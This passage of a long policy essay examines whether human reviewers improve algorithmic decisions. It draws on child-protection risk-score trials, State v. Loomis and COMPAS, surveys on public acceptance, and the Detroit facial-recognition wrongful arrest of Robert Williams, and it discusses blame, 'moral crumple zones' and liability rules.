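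The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores, rather than by following the score. They investigated about 30 percent of children with or without the tool, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see the scores. With the tool, investigators found injuries in about 11 percent of the children they visited, up from 6 percent. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also had somewhat fewer worrying hospital visits later.

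Two children might both score 17 because of old neglect reports, even though one family has since accepted help and a violent partner has just moved in with the other. A team that has heard both allegations can tell these cases apart. Teams' notes mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time more often when the score was available, which suggests that the tool encouraged this kind of comparison. Grimon and Mills think it saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history, but they can't rule out that seeing any number would have reminded teams to consider that history.

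The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, because the law requires some investigations and prohibits others regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills simulated such a group by assuming that the county investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. The outcomes are unknown where the simulated rule disagreed with the workers, so Grimon and Mills made assumptions that favoured the tool. For instance, they assumed that a child whom workers had investigated would have been just as safe without an investigation.

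Workers with the tool did slightly better than the simulated rule under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, but the difference is not statistically significant. Since the assumptions favoured the tool, the result is still some evidence in the workers' favour, though it doesn't prove that they improved on the tool.

The evidence is clearer that the tool alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers without the tool did. When workers had the tool, differences in harm between advantaged and disadvantaged groups shrank by half or more, but these reductions were not statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result because of a problem with a statistical software command. The results for Black children are especially uncertain because the trial included only 170 of them.

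### More placements in Northampton County

A second randomised trial found benefits from a different pattern of decisions. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals of children over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Supervisors who saw a risk score along with the usual records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services for them. Their decisions changed little for children at lower risk. The trial found fewer later reports of maltreatment and no evidence that the score widened racial gaps.

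Officials in Northampton directed more help to the children with the highest scores, while those in Colorado did not. Both approaches may have worked, but they support different views of what the human contributes. Northampton's results are consistent with supervisors following the algorithm's good advice. Fewer later reports are weaker evidence of safety than fewer injuries, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that people were reporting.

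### Why workers may have done better than judges

Most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm. Several differences could explain why child protection workers did better, although no study has tested them separately.

The most likely explanation is that workers had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They knew the allegation, while the judges had little beyond a written report. In Colorado, the text of new allegations never reached the state servers that calculated the scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that leaving some information for the workers to assess also reminded them that their own judgment mattered. But extra information helps only if it is relevant. The weaker judges also considered facts outside the algorithm's data, but those facts predicted little.

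Discussion may also have helped, since a colleague can question a hasty reading of a score, whereas a judge usually decides alone. In Colorado, larger teams had greater gains in fairness on some measures but did not clearly reduce harm more. The county also did not assign team sizes at random. Allegheny County's workers compensated for many wrong scores without a team of this kind, so group discussion can't be essential.

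Colorado's workers also knew what went into the score. Before the trial, they practised on examples such as a child with no recorded history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse. That child would score low, but the law required workers to investigate. At the end of the trial, supervisors still remembered that the tool only summarised the past. This training is more specific than a general warning about automation bias, because reviewers learn which kind of mistake to expect.

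Finally, the Colorado score came without a recommendation. Bail judges had to accept or reject a proposal to release or detain someone, while the social workers could treat a score of 17 as one fact among many. Allegheny's mandatory flag falls between the two, and Fogliato and colleagues found some automation bias there. But the same default seems to have helped narrow the racial gap, so removing recommendations may have a drawback.

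These conditions don't guarantee a large benefit. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a county in the western United States that met most of them. Teams of up to four discussed each report, and the score left out the current allegation and served only as additional information. Because of a technical limitation, morning teams could see the score but afternoon teams could not.

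The tool led teams to investigate fewer low-risk reports and to choose a less intrusive form of investigation more often, but these effects were small and faded over time. The researchers could not identify which reports had gone to morning teams before the tool was introduced, so their comparison is less reliable than a randomised trial.

In the same county, the score alone would have predicted removals over the next two years better than the staff's decisions did. This is only limited evidence in the algorithm's favor, because staff were applying a legal test to a new allegation, and a family can score high without meeting that test.

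### The wider record of people working with AI

Results from experiments in other fields are less favourable. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse 1,955 results from experiments with generative AI. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, so that different tasks can be compared. A positive number means that people and AI together did better.

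| The combination compared with | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of the person and the AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Adding AI to a person usually helped, but using only the person or only the AI, whichever performed better, would usually have helped more. Only 171 of the results in the 2026 review allow a comparison with the better of the two, because most of the experiments did not test the AI by itself.

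The 2024 average combines two opposite results. When the person was better than the AI, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

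This rule is hard to apply to child protection because nobody has established whether workers or tools are better alone. But workers may not need to be better overall if they know more about one part of the decision. The 2026 review supports this idea, since combinations did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Colorado's process roughly fits this pattern, because the tool summarised the past and the team assessed the new allegation.

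The evidence for dividing work between humans and algorithms is tentative, because experiments that do so may also differ in other ways. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 review divided a task in advance. In those three, the human and algorithm together outperformed the better of the two alone by an average of 0.22, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The reviews' findings differ more on explanations. Explaining the AI's output made no significant difference in the 2024 review, but in the 2026 review, human-AI combinations improved more on the person alone when they included explanations. Colorado's workers received no explanation of individual scores, so a general understanding of the inputs may be enough where people can look up the facts.

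### Advising a worker and checking a machine

The randomised trials in child protection compared workers who had a score with workers who did not, so they show that an algorithm can improve decisions people were already making. Justifying many oversight mandates instead requires evidence that adding a person improves decisions software would otherwise make. The first effect can occur without the second. In the experiment with fake hotel reviews, the AI's help made people more accurate, but the AI alone was more accurate still.

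The Colorado teams also worked differently from a clerk who confirms an automated loan refusal every ten seconds. A team heard the allegation before it looked at the score, and about a quarter of discussions lasted 15 minutes or more. The clerk starts from the machine's answer and may have no other evidence. The term "humans in the loop" covers both cases, so it leaves out most of what seems to have made the Colorado teams useful.

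An agency could give its reviewers similar conditions, such as by letting them collect their own evidence, as Australian benefits officers could before Robodebt. But none of the child protection studies randomly assigned some families to have their cases decided by the tool alone, so none directly measured what a reviewer adds to an automatic decision.

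## Does a human reviewer make a flawed system more acceptable?

A reviewer's presence can make an algorithm seem acceptable whether or not the review works. Green considers this effect, called legitimation, the second main flaw of oversight mandates, after reviewers' failure to catch errors.

### Green's argument

Green's argument can be set out in five steps:

1. An algorithm raises serious doubts, because it makes many errors, is biased or ignores something important to the decision.
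2. Officials, courts or vendors answer those doubts by pointing to a person who can override the algorithm.
3. That person can't resolve the doubts.
4. Scrutiny of the algorithm falls anyway, because people believe that someone is checking it.
5. The agency therefore adopts or keeps an algorithm that it should have improved or rejected.

The third step is true of some systems and false of others, so the argument has to be made separately for each one. Allegheny County said its screening tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their discretion. This reasoning matches the second step, but the county's workers did correct many wrong scores and seem to have prevented a wider racial gap.

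Green thinks the need for frequent overrides is a sign of trouble. If officials don't trust an algorithm without them, Green thinks they should improve it, including by adding any important factor it leaves out, or stop using it. This advice is good for inaccurate tools but less convincing for incomplete ones. Colorado's child welfare score left out the new allegation, and the social workers who had heard it seem to have made better decisions with the score than without it.

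Green also has a version of the argument that doesn't need the third step. Suppose a reviewer caught every false match from a police facial recognition system. The police could still use the system for mass surveillance, and critics would find it harder to argue for a ban because those errors were being caught. This version is only as strong as the objection to the surveillance itself, since someone who thinks accurate facial recognition is acceptable would see the perfect reviewer as a solution.

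### State v. Loomis

Green's main example is the sentencing of Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin prosecutors accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included his COMPAS scores, which put him at high risk of misconduct before trial, of reoffending and of violent reoffending. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.

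The prosecutor nevertheless asked the judge to consider the scores in sentencing. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and imposed six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

Loomis argued that using COMPAS had violated his right to due process. Its developer, Northpointe, kept the formula secret, so he couldn't check its accuracy. The scores described groups of offenders rather than him, and they took his gender into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously upheld his sentence but shared several of his concerns.

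Nobody had tested COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and studies elsewhere had reached conflicting conclusions about its accuracy. An analysis of defendants in Broward County, Florida, had found that the tool was far more likely to wrongly rate Black defendants as high risk than white defendants, though Northpointe disputed this. The justices also noted that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision before will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence.

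The court responded by limiting how judges may use the scores:

- They may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.
- A score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community.
- Judges must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.
- Any report containing the scores must warn judges about the secret formula, the use of group data, possible racial bias, the lack of a Wisconsin study and the fact that COMPAS was not developed for sentencing.

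Within these limits, judges may use a score to help them divert low-risk offenders from prison or set conditions such as drug testing. The court relied on judges to disregard scores that didn't fit the defendant, and noted that the state's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10 percent of cases. It answered the objection about secrecy by saying that Loomis could check the 21 answers about his criminal history listed in the COMPAS report and offer other evidence against the scores. He could have corrected a wrong number of arrests this way, but he couldn't dispute how much each arrest counted.

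### Can a score inform a sentence without changing it?

Green finds a contradiction in this reasoning. The court praised risk scores for giving judges better information, yet it upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without the score. A score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that may only confirm what a judge would have decided anyway.

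This criticism fits the court's treatment of Loomis better than its general rule. Suppose a defendant's record would justify probation with either monthly or weekly reporting, and a high score leads the judge to choose weekly. The score has changed the sentence, although other factors independently support that sentence. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to say that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. That distinction makes sense if it means a score can settle a close decision but can't justify a sentence alone.

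The limits on how judges may use risk scores are hard to reconcile. Judges may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison, but they may use it to divert low-risk offenders from prison. If a low score keeps one offender out, a similar offender with a higher score could go to prison because of the score.

It is also hard to check whether a judge has respected the limits. The main evidence that COMPAS made no difference to Loomis's sentence was the judge's own statement, made after Loomis had challenged it. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a risk score. People often don't notice such effects, so a judge could honestly deny them. Loomis's judge had also seen the report's warning about prison and still mentioned the scores when ruling out probation, although the Supreme Court concluded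 that they received "little or no weight".

Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. The court had also refused, over her objection, to accept a brief from Northpointe. She would have required trial judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. The case fits Green's argument well because a court that didn't understand the tool approved it on condition that trial judges, who knew no more about the formula, would use it carefully.

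Equivant, which owns the Northpointe brand, publicised the ruling in a notice titled *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, under the heading "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing", but the notice also quoted the condition that judges observe the court's limitations.

### A precise "second opinion"

Green accuses governments and vendors of praising their algorithms, then citing human oversight when people criticize them. The Austrian employment service, for example, promoted its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise. When the public objected, the service described the output as a "second opinion" that a person had to review.

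The two descriptions can both be true, since a laboratory test can be precise and still be only one of the things a doctor considers. But they imply different things about the adviser who reviews the score. If the algorithm is as precise as the service claimed, most overrides may be mistakes. If it needs careful review, the service should be able to show that advisers recognise its errors. The service could defend the system without evidence for either description by using each one where it helped.

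The advisers' formal role satisfied one Austrian court, which is good evidence for Green's fourth step. The Supreme Administrative Court was not satisfied and wanted to know how advisers actually used the estimates.

### Humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues call the marketing side of this problem "humanwashing", after greenwashing, in which a company makes its products sound better for the environment than they are. A company or writer humanwashes a system by mentioning a "human in the loop" to make it sound safe, without saying what the person does or whether that helps.

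They trace part of the confusion to the word "loop". Early work on remotely controlled machines involved a real loop, in which sensors sent information to an operator, who sent instructions back. But being "kept in the loop" by a colleague only means receiving information, usually without being expected to act on it. A caseworker who receives a copy of every automated decision is in the loop in this everyday sense, but a reader may wrongly assume that the caseworker controls the decisions.

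A true statement can therefore still humanwash a system. "A member of staff sees every decision" would be accurate even if the staff member had no power to change any of them. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person is supposed to have on decisions, and whether there is evidence of that effect.

Organisations can benefit legally from vague claims of this kind. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues predicted in 2019 that companies and public agencies would imitate human involvement to encourage people to adopt automated systems, because openly removing people would alienate some users. Both papers explain why an organisation might exaggerate a reviewer's role, but neither measures how often this happens or whether it works.

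### What surveys show about public acceptance

Surveys have tested whether a human reviewer makes a flawed system more acceptable to the public. Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, asked Americans to rate short descriptions of government decisions, from repairing potholes to granting parole, each with a stated error rate between 10 and 50 percent. In one survey, 294 people rated decisions made by a computer program. In each description, the organisation had hired a professional to oversee the decision, had merely notified citizens about the program, or had done neither. In another survey, 305 people rated the same kinds of decision made by humans.

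In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) asked 1,598 Americans about predictive policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees. They varied how much work the human did. In one version, an official always analysed the case and also looked at the algorithm's assessment. In another, the official had the final say but usually just followed the algorithm.

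| Who decides | Legitimacy, from −100 to +100 (Waldman and Martin) | Fairness, from 1 to 7 (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | −8.72 | 4.89 |
| Algorithm, with a human who oversees it | 8.94 | Not tested |
| Algorithm, with a human who always analyses the case | Not tested | 5.20 |
| Algorithm, with a human who usually defers | Not tested | 4.84 |
| Algorithm alone, citizens notified | −3.86 | Not tested |
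| Algorithm alone | −26.39 (citizens not notified) | 4.64 |

Both experiments support the claim that human oversight makes an algorithm more acceptable. In Waldman and Martin's survey, an overseer raised the rating by about 11 points compared with notification, controlling for the other details in the descriptions. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the error rate lowered the rating by about the same amount, so respondents valued the presence of an overseer about as much as a fall in the error rate from, say, 30 to 20 percent.

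The overseer made the most difference where mistakes could do the most harm, the opposite of what Waldman and Martin had expected. Compared with notification, the gain was 19 points for parole, 17 for policing and 13 for health services. The gain for potholes was only 2 points, which could be due to chance. If the public reacts this way in practice, agencies gain most from advertising a reviewer for the decisions in which a failed review would be most serious.

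Respondents could reasonably have assumed that the overseer would reduce future errors, because the description gave the error rate before it mentioned the overseer. But they had no evidence of this, and the description didn't say what the overseer would do. Respondents rated the algorithm with neither safeguard very low partly because they read that the organisation didn't tell citizens about the program.

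Participants in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study cared about what the reviewer did. An official who analysed every case raised the fairness rating by 0.56 points compared with full automation, while one who usually deferred raised it by 0.20, about a third as much. Participants also rated decisions involving the official who usually deferred about as fair as those made entirely by a human.

These participants knew how often the official deferred, which people outside an agency rarely know. An agency that says only that "an official makes the final decision" might get credit for active review even if that official usually defers. This is an inference, because the experiment didn't test such a vague description.

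Perceived accuracy explained part of the preference for an active official over a human working alone. It didn't explain the dislike of full automation, which still received lower ratings after adjusting for perceived accuracy. People also seem to value human involvement for its own sake. The dislike was mild, however, since even full automation scored above the midpoint of the scale.

Earlier studies were less consistent. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) summarises past research as showing that people generally prefer more human involvement. But Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe a 600-person study by Simmons that found no difference in perceived fairness between bail decisions made with and without a computer program. They also cite work by Nagtegaal in which public employees considered algorithms fairer than people for simple tasks and less fair for complex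 ones.

Procedures also differ in their effects. *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022), a companion study of decisions by companies, found that notices and impact statements generally did not make algorithms seem more legitimate.

Both main experiments recruited people through Amazon's online task marketplace, so the samples don't represent the American public. Participants also judged hypothetical decisions, and someone who has just lost a benefit might care much less about who approved the decision.

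### Did reviewers lead agencies to adopt flawed systems?

The surveys support part of Green's fourth step, because people rate an algorithm more favourably when a human is involved. But the surveys don't show that people then stop scrutinising the algorithm, and they provide no evidence about the officials who choose whether to buy it.

Only cases and argument support the fifth step, that agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected. *Loomis* comes closest to direct evidence. The court said that a sentence determined by COMPAS would raise due process problems, so it approved the tool's use on the condition that judges kept their discretion. But Wisconsin's corrections department had chosen COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012, four years before the ruling. The ruling allowed courts to keep using the scores and is not evidence of why the state adopted the tool.

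Agencies don't always need a human reviewer to justify automation. Michigan's fraud system and Australia's Robodebt went ahead with little or no human review, apparently because the expected savings were justification enough.

Regulators can also recognize when a safeguard is weak. Green, citing Canada's privacy commissioner, reports that the rubber-stamp problem led some regulators to stop calling for GDPR-style limits on solely automated decisions. He considers rules that stress discretion or "meaningful" review more dangerous because their weaknesses are harder to see.

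Oversight mandates therefore plausibly make some bad systems easier to adopt, but nobody can say how many. The cost of employing reviewers may also discourage some agencies from automating at all.

### Reasons to keep a person even if accuracy doesn't improve

Defenders of oversight can accept that reviewers miss many errors and still want a person involved. Green himself cites Reuben Binns, who writes about algorithms and data protection, for the view that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision depends on ethical and contextual questions.

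In the court's example, the violence score may correctly predict the rate of violence among young, unemployed people with early arrests and failed supervision. A defendant who has never hurt anyone can still object that the score treats him as a typical member of that group. A more accurate algorithm wouldn't answer his objection, but a judge could decide that his own conduct should count for more.

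A human decision doesn't guarantee individual justice, though. The Dutch official who thought that a student with a car didn't need a grant was also generalising, and from less evidence than an algorithm would use. Green, citing the legal scholar Aziz Huq, acknowledges that a general right to a human decision may be unwise. It would cover many routine decisions that leave little to interpret, such as calculating a tax refund. The case for human judgment is much stronger in sentencing or child protection.

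A person can also explain a decision and listen to objections. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticises oversight research for concentrating on the AI system's operator, and argues that whether a judge or caseworker exercises sound judgment is not the only central question. For Loomis, the sentencing process had value despite the secret formula, because his lawyer could address the judge, the judge had to give reasons, and higher courts could review them.

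A clerk who confirms automated refusals without contacting the applicants provides none of this. The argument from dignity and explanation therefore supports mandates that require a hearing, reasons and the power to change the result, but not mandates that require only human approval. It also doesn't resolve doubts about accuracy, so an agency that keeps reviewers for the sake of dignity can't use them to reassure the public about its error rate.

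### Compared with what?

Green's conclusion that an agency should have rejected an algorithm also depends on the alternative. If a government responds to his criticism by removing the reviewer and keeping the algorithm, the result could be something like Robodebt. Green explicitly opposes this, saying that governments shouldn't simply remove human oversight.

Removing the algorithm instead leaves officials to decide unaided. The justices in *Loomis* worried about this, noting that choices about treatment and the length of supervision had often depended on "a judge's intuition". If the promise of human control helped the Colorado county introduce its child welfare score, legitimation probably did some good there. Legitimation does harm when it protects a system that is worse than the realistic alternative.

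But the comparison with human decision-makers can also reassure people without good reason. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a survey of 11,000 people in eight European countries about discrimination in public-sector hiring. Half assessed human recruiters first and half assessed AI first. Those who had just thought about human bias viewed AI more favourably, although they had learned nothing about how fair any particular system was. Florian Stoeckel, one of the researchers, warned that people who want the public to accept AI could exploit this by emphasising human failings instead of showing that their own system is fair.

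## Who takes the blame when a reviewed decision goes wrong?

Green argues that oversight mandates reassure the public in advance and also let agencies and vendors shift responsibility onto junior staff when an algorithm causes harm.

### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes a person who takes the blame when a largely automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the person protects the technology's reputation.

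One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for some of the cooling water, so the operators inferred its level from a different tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident.

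Elish means more than scapegoating, because this result can occur without anyone intending it. Under American certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed technicians that no dose had been delivered. Journalists blamed the computer, partly because investigators had spent months tracing the fault before the story became public. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of publicised accidents. Her evidence is a handful of cases and their news coverage, so it can't show how often operators take more blame than they deserve.

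### Binary liability and agency laundering

Wagner argues that most legal rules regulate either human or automated decisions, a pattern he calls "binary liability", and that decisions people and machines make together can fall under neither kind of rule.

*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) describes a moral wrong in which someone responsible for a decision hands part of it to a machine, a process or another person, presents that substitute as neutral or reliable, and so avoids having to explain their own role. In the paper's example, a department chair who wants to abolish a subject appoints a committee that is certain to do so. When colleagues complain, the chair says that the committee decided. A chair who sincerely wanted a democratic decision could appoint a committee and expect the same result without doing anything wrong.

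Suppose software rejects a valid benefit claim and a clerk confirms the rejection in ten seconds. If the newspapers blame the clerk, the clerk is a moral crumple zone. If a court finds that the rules on automation don't apply because a clerk took part, and that the clerk wasn't negligent, the claimant is in Wagner's gap and may have nobody to sue. If the director who chose the software's settings tells claimants only that "an official decided", the director is laundering agency.

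Blame can also move away from the reviewer, as with the Kentucky judges who seem to have used recommendations as cover for releasing defendants.

### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Michigan State Police ran a still from the store's video through facial recognition software, which returned an old driver's licence photo of Robert Williams as a possible match. Williams had been nowhere near the store, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case summary by the ACLU, which represented him. Police arrested him in January 2020 in front of his wife and daughters and held him for 30 hours.

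*Police Practices and Training Expert Report of Perry Tarrant* (Tarrant, 2023) gives the most detailed account of the investigation. Tarrant, a former assistant police chief, was a paid expert for Williams's side, but he worked largely from police records and sworn testimony.

The detective who requested the warrant took over the case in May 2019. He had been a detective for five weeks and had no detective training, and his predecessor had left no notes. The employees who had seen the thief declined to take part in a photo lineup, so he showed six photographs, including one of Williams, to a security contractor's investigator, who had seen the thief only on video. She already knew that the software had found a match, and she compared the photographs with a still from the same video.

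This lineup added very little evidence. The software had picked Williams because his photograph resembled the thief's image, so a person comparing the same image with Williams and five other men would probably pick him too, whether or not he was guilty. But the detective believed the match and the lineup together gave him probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

Others could have stopped the case. The sergeant who approved the warrant request had never worked on investigations and later testified that he wasn't sure what probable cause meant. A prosecutor and a magistrate then approved the warrant. The detective also testified that a captain had urged him to submit the request before any lineup, since prosecutors "would kick it back if [it] wasn't enough". The captain doesn't recall this. If the detective is right, an extra layer of review made the police less careful, because they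 expected someone else to catch any mistakes.

### What the officers could have prevented

| Failure | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| Nobody asked Williams for an alibi before the arrest | The detective |
| The warrant request didn't make clear that the witness had only seen the video | The detective and the sergeant who approved it |
| An untrained detective had no guidance on following up a match | The department |
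| A supervisor with no investigative experience could approve a warrant request | The department |
| State police rated the image "poor", and Williams appeared in only one of three sets of results, but the detective knew neither fact | The state police by volunteering the information, or the detective by asking |
| The company that sold the software did not formally measure its accuracy or bias | The vendor |

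The detective bears a substantial share of the blame. The report of the match warned that it was only a lead, and Tarrant concludes that the detective knew he needed more evidence. The detective had months to interview Williams.

But he couldn't write the department's policy or design its training. BridgeDetroit reports that Detroit bought its own facial recognition software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy. By Tarrant's dates, the department's full policy took effect in September 2019, seven weeks after the detective requested the warrant. Quartz's *The unknown firms whose facial recognition led to a false arrest* nevertheless describes the officers as circumventing a rule against arrests based solely on a match.

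Supervisors also missed a warning. In May 2019 the same detective had worked on another facial recognition case, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

### Who took the blame

When the arrest became public in June 2020, police chief James Craig apologised, blamed "shoddy investigative work" and stood by the software (Kelly, 2020, *‘Shoddy investigative work’*). The city's lawyer told Cities Today that the cause was a shoddy investigation, "not faulty technology".

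The software came from a reseller, DataWorks Plus, and used algorithms from NEC and Rank One Computing. Rank One's chief executive told Quartz that the police had broken with industry best practice by treating a match as grounds for an arrest. The other two companies didn't respond. According to Global News, Rank One also promised to add a legal way to revoke access for misuse and to review possible technical safeguards. That promise suggests a vendor has some control over how police use its product. A DataWorks manager had told the *New York Times*, in an article reposted by the AI Incident Database, that his company's checks of such algorithms were not "scientific".

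These statements fit Elish's theory well, since they blame the people and protect the technology. They are also partly true, because an ordinary investigation would probably have cleared Williams despite the software's false match.

The formal discipline fits the theory less well, because the person nearest the failure escaped punishment while a senior officer lost rank. According to Tarrant, internal investigators found that a captain had neglected his duty to supervise and train staff. They also faulted the first detective for failing to document the case, and a lieutenant for not making sure that he did. They took no action against the detective who requested the warrant. Craig testified that he demoted the captain, partly because of this case.

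The charge of agency laundering is also only partly convincing. The department publicly emphasized bad police work, but Craig told the city's police board that the lack of a facial recognition policy had contributed, an explanation that someone laundering their agency would avoid.

### What the settlement changed

Williams sued the detective, the police chief and the city. Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) sets out the other terms, under which the city did not admit liability:

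- Police need independent, reliable evidence for an arrest, beyond a match and a lineup.
- Lineups may not use a photograph from a facial recognition search or a witness who didn't see the crime.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each match, and their report must disclose weaknesses in the image.
- The department must train its staff and audit its past arrests and warrants based on facial recognition, going back to 2017.
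- The court can enforce the agreement for four years.

Most of these terms address failures that no single detective could have corrected. The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2023), a revision from that August, had already added rules on supervision and steps for establishing probable cause.

That revision followed another wrongful arrest. In February 2023, Detroit police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking. Craig's successor blamed the arrest on human error and defended the technology, according to BridgeDetroit. Woodruff's lawsuit was less successful than Williams's. *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, rules in favour of a detective, the only defendant. According to Michigan Public, the judge found the arrest troubling but concluded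 that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the detective lacked probable cause. The carjacking victim had picked Woodruff out of a lineup that police assembled after a facial recognition search. Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal.

The ruling shows the danger of making compensation depend on one officer's fault. When an officer acts lawfully on bad information, the person wrongly arrested gets nothing from that officer.

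Detroit police have since run fewer facial recognition searches, which Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* (2026) links to the stricter rules. Fewer searches mean fewer chances for a false match, but the drop doesn't show that police handle the remaining matches better.

### The case for a named reviewer

People who expect to answer for a decision may make it more carefully. In a 2000 follow-up to their cockpit experiments, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors. This supports holding reviewers accountable for checking properly, which is different from holding them liable for every bad outcome.

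Having a named official also helps victims start seeking redress. Williams's lawsuit against the detective and the city produced much of the evidence about missing training and policies. Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since society can't hold a machine accountable in the same way.

Some operators are at fault. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not to blame but that the backup driver might face charges. Elish points out that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in safety features were switched off in autonomous mode. But the driver had also been looking at her phone, and the US National Transportation Safety Board eventually blamed both her distraction and Uber's poor safety planning and supervision.

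### Rules that avoid the either-or choice

EU law on aviation incident reporting defines a principle called just culture. Organisations should not punish front-line staff for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but should not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The aim is to get people to report mistakes so that others can remove the causes. By this standard, Detroit's police department should probably train a detective who trusted a match too much, since it had taught its detectives nothing about the technology, but it should discipline one who knowingly hid from a magistrate that a witness hadn't seen the crime.

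Detroit's new policy is harsher: it treats any violation as major misconduct, for which the penalty is dismissal. This may deter carelessness, but an officer who realises she has misused a match now has a strong reason to keep quiet.

Just culture doesn't compensate victims, so a separate rule must settle who pays. One option is to make the organisation liable. In Germany, the state generally pays when an official breaches a duty to a member of the public, and can recover the money from the official only for intent or gross negligence. The claimant must still show that an official breached a duty, which may be difficult if a clerk reasonably trusted faulty software. US federal civil rights law is stricter towards claimants. A city isn't liable merely because it employs the officer at fault, so the claimant must show that the city's policies, customs or lack of training caused the violation.

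Another option is to match a reviewer's liability to their actual control. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, offer a way to classify that control. They model the system as a program that can pause to put questions to a person, and distinguish three arrangements:

- In trivial monitoring, the person can only let the process continue or stop it, like a driver who accepts or rejects a single suggested route.
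- In endpoint action, the person's answer to one question settles the result, as when the driver chooses from several routes.
- In involved interaction, the person and the program shape the result together over many exchanges.

A person who can only stop a process shouldn't be liable for failing to find a better answer, though they might be liable for ignoring a clear warning. Chiodo and colleagues argue that when a person is more involved and has more exchanges with the system, it is easier to explain how the system reached its result but harder to attribute responsibility for it, because each contribution affects the next.

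The classification can't settle liability on its own. In theory, a program could replace 20 yes-or-no questions with one choice from a list of more than a million options, but nobody could use the list, and Chiodo and colleagues recognise such human limits. A court would still have to consider the reviewer's time, training, information and authority, which are similar to Wagner's criteria. On that basis, the Detroit detective would be responsible for the missing interview but not for the missing policy.

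European legislators had a chance to address shared responsibility in the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. But the exclusion mentioned earlier, for systems that only advised a person who then acted, was an almost pure case of binary liability because it rested on the assumption that claimants could trace the harm to that person.

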